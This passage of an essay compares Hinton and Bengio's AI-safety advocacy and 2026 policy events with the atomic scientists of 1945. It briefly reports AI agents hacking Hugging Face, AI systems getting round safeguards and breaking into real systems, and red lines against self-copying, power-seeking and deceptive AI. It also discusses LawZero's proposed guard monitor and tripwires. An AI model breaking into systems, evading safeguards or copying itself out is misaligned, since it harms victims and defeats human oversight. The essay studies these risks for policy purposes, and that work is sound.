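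Some of that caution probably came from the co-authors, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. LeCun did not join them, as Jucan (2026) notes in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. Bengio's first letter asked companies to stop immediately, while the paper mostly asks governments to prepare to make them stop. This is a smaller request, but a legislature could turn it into law.

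### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit also gave Bengio his most official role, as chair of a scientific report on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might reduce them. He and his co-writers published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About thirty countries, the United Nations and the European Union have nominated experts to advise on the report, and the British government supports it.

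The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, summarises the evidence, including what experts disagree about. It doesn't recommend policies, so Bengio can't use it to call for a slowdown. This makes its writers more like the UN's climate panel than like any of the atomic scientists' organisations. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants also worked for a government, but their job was to propose a plan.

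The report's restraint gives it authority. An official who wants to raise loss of control in a meeting can cite a document that dozens of governments helped to produce, instead of one professor's opinion. But officials can ignore it. About two weeks after the first edition came out, a global AI summit in Paris ended with a statement mostly about economic opportunity. Parmy Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, saying that the summit should at least have addressed the concerns in the report. The United States and Britain refused to sign even this mild statement. A year later, *TIME* reported that the United States had also declined to back the second edition, though it had supported the first.

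### A Pugwash for AI

In *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy* (April 2024), the investor Chehadé called for a "Pugwash Conference for AI scientists". He wanted no more than two dozen people like Hinton, from all the main AI countries and free of business and political interests. They would write a set of rules for companies to adopt voluntarily, and governments would step in only when necessary. Chehadé called this a proven approach for nuclear technology. The history he cites doesn't really support him, because the Pugwash scientists gave advice and governments wrote the treaties. A company could also ignore the scientists' rules if it found them expensive.

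In October 2023 Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and two colleagues held the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at a country house in England. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At the Beijing meeting, in March 2024, the participants recalled how scientists and governments had worked together to avoid nuclear war, and agreed on red lines for AI. They said nobody should build systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, carry out cyberattacks or help make weapons of mass destruction.

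Hinton and Bengio both signed the statement from Venice that September. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI could soon be beyond our control*, describes what the signers wanted:

- authorities in each country to deal with AI incidents, and later an international body to make sure that states take minimum precautions
- promises from developers not to cross the red lines
- money from governments, philanthropists and companies for independent research on checking AI systems

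The minimum precautions included registering models and setting "tripwires", which are warning signs that everyone has agreed on in advance. For example, if a model copied itself to an outside computer during a test, its developer might have to stop training it and tell the government.

The Dialogues resemble Pugwash more closely than anything else the two men have done. They are small meetings of scientists from rival countries who attend as individuals. The participants usually publish a joint statement, whereas Pugwash did its most useful work in private. Nobody has yet shown that the Dialogues changed a government's position. This doesn't count heavily against them, since the treaty on missile defence came fifteen years after the first Pugwash meeting, and some of the best evidence for Pugwash's influence comes from a Soviet report that was not public at the time.

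### LawZero

In October 2023 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) ran an interview with Bengio headed "We need a humanity defense organization". That autumn he proposed in the *Journal of Democracy* that democratic countries fund a network of non-profit laboratories to develop safe AI and defend people against dangerous systems. He launched LawZero in June 2025, and it now looks like the first part of that network. The atomic scientists never had a similar organization, because nobody thought the dangers of the bomb could be solved by building a safer one.

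LawZero wants to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI. Companies train today's agents to achieve goals, which gives the agents a reason to get around anything in their way. A Scientist AI would have no goals and would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It could also act as a guard for other systems, which is why BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* calls it an AI babysitter. The guard would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and the software would block the action if that probability was too high.

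LawZero's guard would have to work extremely well. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of them is dangerous, and the guard wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would stop about 100 harmless actions for every dangerous one, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to switch it off. LawZero has yet to show that the guard can do much better than this, and that companies will use it.

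On 16 September 2026 Canada and Germany announced that they would give LawZero up to CAN$300 million. This appears to be the same money that Bengio, in his letter, puts at more than US$200 million. The Straits Times printed a report that LawZero "was awarded" the full amount, but LawZero (2026) wrote "up to" in its announcement, so the final figure could be lower. LawZero plans to spend the money on researchers, a Berlin office and its own computing centre in Canada.

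This funding is the easiest to measure of everything the two men have obtained from governments, but it doesn't prove that the governments share Bengio's fears. In the same announcement, the Canadian minister for AI talked about building AI "on Canadian terms", and the industry minister talked about good jobs. Only the German minister mentioned AI agents that people might not be able to control, and he wanted technological sovereignty too. According to BetaKit, LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from government pressure. Resisting that pressure will be harder now that so much of its money comes from two governments.

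### What is missing

Neither man has an organization like the Federation of American Scientists, with its nearly 2,500 members. The superintelligence statement has many times more signatures, but signing takes a minute and commits nobody to anything. Small staffs at non-profits such as the Future of Life Institute write and publish these statements, and the signers don't pay dues, elect leaders or hold meetings.

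A membership body would be useful because teaching politicians takes a long time. In late 1945 the physicists could spend weeks explaining nuclear physics to senators because there were enough of them to share the work. Hinton and Bengio can each be in only one place at a time, and they campaign mostly through interviews. Hinton is 78, according to Portfolio, and nobody as famous is waiting to take over from him.

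AI researchers may find it harder to organise than the physicists did. Many of the best-informed researchers work for competing companies, and leading figures such as LeCun reject the warning. The physicists disagreed about politics, but hardly any doubted that the bomb was dangerous. The Federation began with one secretary, so a shortage of money can't be the main obstacle.

### Washington

On 16 September 2026, Hinton briefed members of Congress privately at Senator Bernie Sanders's invitation. The other two speakers were Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). Asked afterwards how long lawmakers had, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) also quotes him as saying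 that AI was now designing better AI and that "we need to slow down".

The meeting was meant to be bipartisan, but only one Republican senator came, and nobody testified under oath or took minutes, according to HuffPost Greece. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* reports that Sanders sensed growing urgency in Congress, though he had called the meeting and so had reason to say this. Ted Lieu, a Democrat in the House, said that recent events were like science fiction and that humans must control AI rather than the reverse. The House then recessed for the midterm elections, and NDTV Profit described serious AI regulation in the Senate as stalled.

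Hinton and Bengio have had access to lawmakers. Bengio testified to a Senate subcommittee as early as July 2023. But the senators who heard the physicists in 1945 belonged to a committee that was writing a bill, and most of those who heard Hinton could not pass one.

President Trump was even less receptive, dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes" two days before the briefing. But on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

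Hinton and Bengio had called for independent auditing in a paper published one day before the accord, far too late for the paper to have caused it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had also called for outside evaluators earlier that month, so the idea of an outside auditor could easily have come from the companies.

### Finland's proposal and the Paris call

The day before Hinton's briefing, Bengio told the news agency AFP that AI was an international challenge "a bit like nuclear weapons" and needed institutions and treaties. Six days later, presidents and ministers took a step in that direction by signing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), organised by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The signers want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine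 them. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating" an institution that would set standards, help with verification and call states together when AI passes certain levels of ability.

The call had 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Many news reports mistakenly counted 22 countries. By November Stubb had the support of 32 other countries, according to Portfolio, and Hinton was backing the plan. More importantly, the United States and China did not sign, and neither did Britain or France at the launch. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding and doesn't specify which levels of ability would count.

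The plan also omits the slowdown that Hinton had told Congress was necessary. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately did not ask for one, or for a pause. That may have been wise, because Washington and Beijing had both rejected slowing down, according to *22 nations, incluant plusieurs pays européens, soutiennent l'appel visant à maintenir l'IA* (2026). Hinton presumably supports the plan because he thinks it is better than nothing.

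Stubb would personally like a new UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would be much weaker than the authority proposed in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which would have run the dangerous nuclear plants itself. Governments can agree to a weaker plan more easily, but Stubb needs the agreement of both the American and Chinese governments, while Baruch needed only Stalin's.

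On 9 November President Macron of France brought together about fifty leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and online. Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the resulting "Paris call". The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down if things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Hinton and Bengio had been calling for measures like these. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists LawZero among the other organisations that signed.

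In a post quoted by NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The others could do little more than object if a company decided not to shut down a dangerous system.

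### Public opinion

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. Bengio signed the pause letter and Hinton left Google during those eight months, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time, and the poll can't separate the effects of these events.

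The figure was then 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025, although both men kept warning people and Hinton won a Nobel Prize. Their warnings may have moved opinion in 2023, but later ones did not move it further. But the question is a poor measure of their success, because someone who worries about losing a job gives the same answer as someone who worries about extinction.

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults on superhuman AI, the subject of Hinton and Bengio's warnings, alongside the superintelligence statement. In the poll, 64 per cent thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute was campaigning for a ban at the time, and its wording encouraged these answers, since few people would choose an unsafe machine over a safe one.

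There is better evidence that such warnings can change individuals' opinions. In online experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed some participants headlines describing AI as a catastrophic threat. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe and stayed just as worried about immediate harms such as bias. But the researchers measured opinions soon after participants read the headlines, so the effect may have faded within days. They also didn't test whether Hinton's name strengthens the effect.

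Even lasting fear might not help Hinton and Bengio. Boyer thinks the physicists' campaign made Americans want their country to have more bombs than Russia. Americans frightened of powerful AI could similarly decide that it is safest for America to build it first. Trump already gives competition with China as a reason to let the companies regulate themselves.

### Rules that companies must follow

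Most of what governments have agreed so far is voluntary. The clearest exception is the EU's AI Act, which puts legal duties on companies that offer powerful general-purpose models. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can meet those duties, and Bengio was one of the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter. Companies may decline to sign the code, but they still have to obey the Act. Bengio's work on the code is the closest that either he or Hinton has come to Condon's work on the McMahon bill.

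California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025, and New York has one that takes effect in January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Hinton and Bengio had publicly supported an earlier California bill, stricter than either law, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Legislators might not have kept trying if nobody well known had supported that bill.

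These rules do little about the danger the two men stressed most in September 2026. Chan and colleagues write that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI systems that companies use internally for research, or don't specify what companies must report. They cite the California and New York laws and the European code that Bengio helped draft. A company could therefore automate most of its research before any government found out.

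### Warnings, incidents and company statements

Official attention to AI rose sharply in 2026, probably more because of events than because of Hinton and Bengio's campaigns. The two men had been giving much the same warning since 2023. Participants at Macron's summit in February 2025 largely ignored Bengio's report, but in November 2026 Macron gathered leaders to discuss independent testing and loss of control. By then, AI agents had broken into a real company's systems, and executives were warning about the speed of their own industry.

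The officials' statements support the same conclusion. The Finnish and Norwegian text first cites AI systems that got round safeguards and broke into real systems, then mentions warnings by "leading scientists and executives" in a single phrase. On 16 September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she would invite the big laboratories for talks to support industry efforts to "pace the frontier", a phrase from an essay Amodei had published four days earlier.

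News coverage mixes the causes too. Bradley Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported the September paper alongside news that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases of worrying behaviour by their models. A senator who called for a new law after reading the article would find it hard to say which of the two had convinced her.

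The best case for Hinton and Bengio is that they had proposals ready when the incidents happened. The Venice statement of 2024 called for an international body and tripwires, and two years later Stubb and Støre suggested an institution that would bring states together when AI crossed certain thresholds. The proposals are similar enough to suggest that the scientists' ideas had spread. But frontier AI companies had been using similar thresholds in their own safety policies since 2023, so Stubb and Støre may have taken the idea from them.

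Hinton and Bengio may also have influenced the companies. Hinton taught Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, and both men have trained many other researchers in the industry. Some of the executives and employees who gave warnings in 2026 may have first taken the danger seriously because of Hinton or Bengio. If so, counting company statements as a separate cause gives the two men too little credit. Nobody has measured this influence, and it would be difficult to measure.

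A fairer test of their own influence would be a warning they gave when nothing dramatic was happening. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 comes close, because it appeared nine months before the attack on Hugging Face. It got a lot of publicity and many signatures, but no government adopted the ban it called for.

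## What changes when companies own the technology?

The Manhattan Project cost American taxpayers about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published after the companies' first-quarter results. That is about twenty times the cost of the Manhattan Project after adjusting for inflation, though not all of it is for AI, because the same data centres store people's photographs and run ordinary business software.

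Private companies worked on the bomb too. DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State. Critics had called the company a merchant of death for its profits from explosives in the First World War, so this time it accepted only its costs plus a one-dollar fee. The scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory worked for the University of Chicago, not the army.

The government owned the plants, the patents and the bombs. DuPont couldn't sell plutonium to anyone else and would have lost almost nothing if Truman had decided to stop the weapons program. A frontier AI company owns its models and has to sell them, which changes a worried employee's position considerably.

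### Shares

Manhattan Project physicists earned ordinary salaries and owned no share of the technology they built. Anthropic's staff own a large part of their company, which first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so the average option was worth about $80 that day.

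The employees' holdings totalled nearly $250 billion. That averages over $40 million for each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, though a few hundred early employees hold far more than the rest and former staff probably own some of it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders together own about 10 per cent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

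Suppose a researcher with $10 million in shares thinks the next model needs six more months of testing. If the delay would cut the share price by 10 per cent, she would lose $1 million, and the colleagues she has to persuade would lose money too. This could affect her judgment even if she isn't greedy. Bengio says he fooled himself for years because he loved his work, and a fortune would presumably make self-deception easier.

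Some employees say the money doesn't sway them. Drake Thomas, who works on risk at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, Nautilus reports. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. They may well mean it, but people who plan to give their shares to charity still have a reason to want the share price to be high.

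Anthropic has also made computing commitments of nearly $900 billion, according to The Korea Times, and Kennedy notes that it has yet to make a net profit. If it slowed its research, it could use the chips to serve existing customers instead, but its sales would still need to grow fast enough to pay for the chips.

### Secrecy

A physicist who gave the Franck Report to a newspaper in June 1945 would have risked prison. AI companies rely mainly on contracts and trade-secret law. Employees promise not to reveal confidential information, and some also sign a non-disparagement clause, promising not to criticise the company even when the facts are public. Until May 2024, OpenAI warned departing staff in their exit papers that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed such a clause. When journalists found out, Altman apologised and the company dropped the threat.

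The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for protection from retaliation. They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Hinton and Bengio endorsed the letter. The signers noted that ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report crimes, and building a risky model usually isn't a crime. California's 2025 law on frontier AI partly fills this gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess such risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but not when they report it to a newspaper.

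Employees of AI companies are still much freer than the physicists were to say what they think. In 1942 Groves wanted to intern Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. An AI company can fire or sue employees who criticize it, but it can't imprison them or classify their opinions.

When companies own the technology, evidence is harder to make public. The army's main reason for secrecy ended with the war, but the law protects a trade secret for as long as it stays secret and valuable. An employee can warn the public but may not be able to release the test results that frightened her.

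Anthropic's listing may help a little, because misleading investors is illegal. An employee who knows that a company has lied to investors about its safety tests can report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which sometimes pays rewards.

### Workers' leverage

Belfield (2020) argued in *Activism by the AI Community* that AI researchers had unusual power over their employers because they were scarce. He used labour economics' definition of bargaining power, which is the ability to impose costs on the other side if you can't agree, and to avoid or absorb your own. A good researcher could leave for an equally well-paid job, and the company would struggle to find a replacement.

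Belfield's best example is Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI analysed drone footage. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against it, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Szilard's petition, by comparison, had 70 signatures and got no reply. But Belfield noted that tech workers had few unions, that confidentiality agreements silenced many of them, and that universities were training more AI researchers every year.

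Later events only partly support him. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. The atomic scientists never succeeded so quickly, but OpenAI's employees used their power to bring back their boss rather than restrain him. Many of them also expected to get rich from a share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt.

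Google became less willing to yield to its employees. In 2024 it fired about fifty of them after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped its promise, made after Maven, not to build AI for weapons.

In early 2026 Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking for limits on such use. They accused officials of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway, though it said the deal included limits.

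AI employees have more leverage than the physicists did, but probably less than Belfield thought, and they may not keep it for long. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The people who design the largest training runs are still very hard to replace. But a company that automates its research will need fewer researchers, so their threats to leave would be more effective now than later.

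### Lobbying

The War Department lobbied hard for the May-Johnson bill, but it couldn't spend money to re-elect a congressman. AI companies and their investors can do so through super PACs, political funds that may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with a candidate. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch one with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation.

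Some of the industry's money supports regulation, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want safeguards on AI. The atomic scientists had no rich company on their side.

Hinton remains suspicious of companies' claims to want regulation. NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* quotes him as saying that "if you suggest any particular regulation, they don't want it". This was mostly true of the California bill that he and Bengio supported in 2024, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it gave that bill lukewarm support after getting changes, and endorsed the weaker law that California passed the following year.

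Hinton wants an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Tom's Guide reports that he wants companies to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before they can release it. He compared the present system to the treatment of thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, where the lawsuits came only after the harm. The example supports his case because an FDA reviewer refused to approve thalidomide while European countries allowed its sale.

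Companies have a reason to resist such a rule, because by the time a model is ready for inspection, they have already paid to train it and have not yet earned anything from it. President Trump prefers to let the industry regulate itself. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* reports that Hinton replied by asking whether tobacco companies should have designed the warnings on their own packets, which he imagined them printing in tiny dark grey letters on black.

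### Customers

In 1945 the U.S. government was the atomic bomb's only customer. It could have stopped making bombs without taking away anything that households used, and the cheap electricity that some physicists hoped for was still years away. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI, and many businesses and government offices have built it into their work. If Hinton asks for slower development, he is asking some of these users to wait longer for something they want.

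Stock-market listings give even more people an interest in the companies' success. Many pension savers own index-tracking funds, which automatically buy shares in most large companies. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that by the end of the year these funds will have bought up to 30 per cent of the shares Anthropic offered. A teacher who has never used a chatbot could therefore lose a little of her pension if a new law made Anthropic less profitable.

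Customers can also help dissenters. Belfield thought companies that sell to the public were more sensitive to public opinion, and the reaction to OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon supports this. Many users were angry about the deal, and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, went to the top of Apple's American download chart. The atomic scientists lacked this kind of support because nuclear weapons had no consumers who could switch to a competitor.

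People can use AI and still dislike the industry. In the November 2026 elections, voters approved 37 measures to restrict data centres, according to a tally cited by Tom's Guide.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of rival AI companies published a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers that day, including Amodei, all employed at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026) found 1,324 names a few days later, including OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

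The signers were worried about AI systems taking over AI research. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this ever became necessary, but didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

AI companies needed the government's help to slow down because they faced what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both be safer if both slowed down, but if only one slows, it loses customers and investors to the other. If its rival slows, a company can win the rival's customers by carrying on. Each does better by carrying on whatever the other does, so neither slows. They can't easily agree privately to slow down, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking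 antitrust law.

These employees were in the position closest to that of the Metallurgical Laboratory's scientists. Both groups were working on the technology, knew things the public didn't, and appealed collectively to the US government before any great disaster. Hinton and Bengio share only the appeal, because neither works at a frontier AI company.

But the employees took much less risk. Groves was looking for evidence against Szilard while Szilard was still collecting signatures, whereas the bosses of the people who signed in 2026 signed too. The employees also asked for less. Szilard wanted Truman to hold back a particular weapon within weeks, while the employees wanted the ability to slow down one day. The Chicago laboratory had finished most of its wartime work by the summer of 1945, so its scientists could oppose the use of the bomb without giving up their own research, whereas the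 AI employees went back to work on the next model.

Google's Maven letter is closer to Szilard's petition in that its signers told their own employer to stop something it was already doing. However, they objected to the military use of an ordinary image-recognition system, not to a danger to everyone.

### Warnings from the owners

According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

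On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they advance, and governments would cooperate across borders. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* reports that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

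Outside evaluators would help with two of the problems above, because they could see how a company trains a model without owning shares in it. But a company that invites evaluators can choose them and limit what they publish, unless the law prevents it. The other two steps would slow AI down much more, and Amodei can't take either alone.

The closest parallel to Amodei in 1945 is Henry Stimson, whose War Department was in charge of the bomb. That September, shortly before he retired, Stimson urged Truman to approach the Soviet Union directly about controlling the weapon. He had nothing to sell, whereas Anthropic offered its shares to the public two months after Amodei's essay.

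### Are the warnings marketing?

The investor Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, doesn't believe the executives. According to NDTV, he suggests that AI progress has slowed and they need an excuse, or that they are making AI sound powerful to raise their companies' valuations before going public.

The second explanation fits the timing. Quartz had also read Amodei's earlier essay, from January 2026, as partly a "positioning statement" for his company. His warnings didn't deter investors. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share and ended up charging $83. A frightening forecast may even help sell shares, if the investor Paul Kedrosky is right. He told Kennedy that buying the shares felt like catching "the last plane out of Saigon", because people wanted to make some money from AI before something worse happened, such as losing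 their jobs to it.

Burry's first explanation is weaker, because agents' ability to break into a real company doesn't suggest that the technology is in trouble. Neither explanation accounts for Hinton and Bengio, who gave much the same warning for years and weren't selling a chatbot. Warnings are also commercially risky because they give politicians a reason to regulate.

What AI companies have given up is better evidence of their executives' beliefs than what the executives say. Anthropic lost government business when it refused the Pentagon's terms, although it also gained customers. OpenAI delayed income when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions suggest that the executives believe at least part of what they say. They probably also know that saying it helps them, but they can still be sincere. The physicists who fought the May-Johnson bill were protecting their own careers, and they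 were still right that its secrecy rules were too strict.

Critics also charge that big companies want rules because rules keep out rivals. Rules can do this when compliance costs every company about the same. If testing a model costs $20 million, that is 0.1 per cent of sales for a company with sales of $20 billion and 40 per cent for one with sales of $50 million.

Critics make this charge especially about Anthropic's stance on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 many technology companies signed a letter defending such models, and Willison points out that Anthropic did not. Anthropic published its own position three days later. Amodei warned that people could misuse AI models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale "distillation", in which one company trains its model on the answers of another company's model.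 He also said that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models.

A crackdown on distillation would plainly help Anthropic's business. But the charge of self-interest is weaker for the laws that Anthropic has supported. California's law puts most of its duties on the largest developers, so it burdens Anthropic more than its small competitors.

### "They'd rather have the money"

Hinton has been blunter about some of the other executives. In his November 2026 *Guardian* interview, he said that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Altman understand the risks and don't care. "They'd rather have the money," he said, according to Tom's Guide. Știrile ProTV reports that he also said he didn't trust Altman at all. Altman had said in September that the world should trust OpenAI to do the right thing.

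Hinton can't know what these men feel, and some of them may care more about winning than about money. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and Musk was already so rich that another billion could hardly matter to him.

Hinton has elsewhere given a better explanation, which doesn't depend on anyone's character. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, that the owners are motivated by short-term profits and the researchers by curiosity. If so, replacing Altman with a kinder man would change less than Hinton's remark suggests, because the new chief executive would have the same investors and competitors.

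Hinton has made money from AI by selling his company to Google and working there for ten years. He was also an early investor in Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models, and it isn't clear what he owns now. These ties would give him a reason to praise AI, so they don't explain why he warns against it.

The software company ServiceNow bought Bengio's start-up, Element AI, in 2020, reportedly for about $230 million. He now has an interest in public concern about AI rather than in its commercial success, because his nonprofit, LawZero, would find it harder to raise money if people stopped worrying.

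Szilard had a financial interest too. In 1943, after a long quarrel over patents, the army paid him about $15,000 for his rights in the nuclear reactor. When he started his petition two years later, he had no more money to gain from the bomb, whereas most of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" still had money to gain from AI.

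## What changes when there is no single wartime project?

In July 1945 Szilard knew whom to petition, because the US government had paid for the bomb, owned it and would decide how to use it. One order from Truman could have stopped the work. An AI researcher who wants to stop development today has to persuade the heads of several American companies, the president or Congress, and then the Chinese government and the companies it oversees. If only one of them refuses, it can continue and may end up ahead.

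The Manhattan Project's scientists also had three advantages that AI researchers have only in part or not at all. Their reason for building the bomb could disappear, they worked beside many of the colleagues they needed to persuade, and when the war ended they were in the only country that had the bomb.

### Finding each other

Szilard could collect most of his signatures at one laboratory. Many of the older physicists had known one another since the 1920s, when they studied in the same few European cities. But Groves forbade most scientists to discuss their work with people at other sites, and by Teller's account Oppenheimer talked him out of circulating the petition at Los Alamos.

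In some ways AI researchers are better placed than the atomic scientists were. They meet at conferences that draw more than ten thousand people and argue online every day, and over a thousand employees of rival companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". But the signatories asked for help from the US government, which has no authority over a laboratory in Beijing.

### The German bomb

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl say that fear of a Nazi bomb was the key motive for most of those who argued for an American one or worked on it, and that this fear was mistaken.

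The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German chemists had discovered fission, the German army began research on it in 1939, and from 1940 Germany controlled the world's main heavy-water plant, in Norway. But in June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist on the German project, met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and Speer concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Belfield and Ruhl write that Hitler decided against an all-out effort that month. By Speer's own account he mentioned the subject to Hitler only briefly, so the decision was probably more Speer's and the army's than Hitler's. The German physicists kept working on a small reactor, which never sustained a chain reaction. Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project three months after Speer and Heisenberg met, so most of the American work took place after Germany had decided against an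 all-out effort.

Allied officials took more than two years to be sure of this. The American Alsos mission followed the armies across Europe, and in late November 1944 its scientific leader, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers that a German colleague had left behind in Strasbourg. He judged that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940. Goudsmit later recalled telling an army officer how wonderful it was that Germany had no bomb, because now the Americans wouldn't have to use theirs. The officer replied that if the Americans had such a weapon, they would use it.

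The officer understood the government better than Goudsmit did. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project had already discussed a first target and favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, a base in the Pacific, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. Many of the scientists at the time thought they were protecting the world from Hitler.

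Rotblat left when he heard the news about Germany, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Besides the reasons they gave him, the timing probably mattered. The proof came while the war with Japan continued and the plants were close to delivering material for the first bombs, and many scientists did not hear of it for months. Someone who had spent two years on a bomb and was half a year from seeing whether it worked would not have found it easy to reconsider whether to keep working on it.

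Some of the atomic scientists did reopen the question. Szilard recalled that in 1945 he stopped worrying about what Germany might do with a bomb and began to worry about what the United States might do with one. Franck's committee finished its report about five weeks after Germany surrendered, and Szilard's final petition followed five weeks later. Their case would have been much weaker without that surrender.

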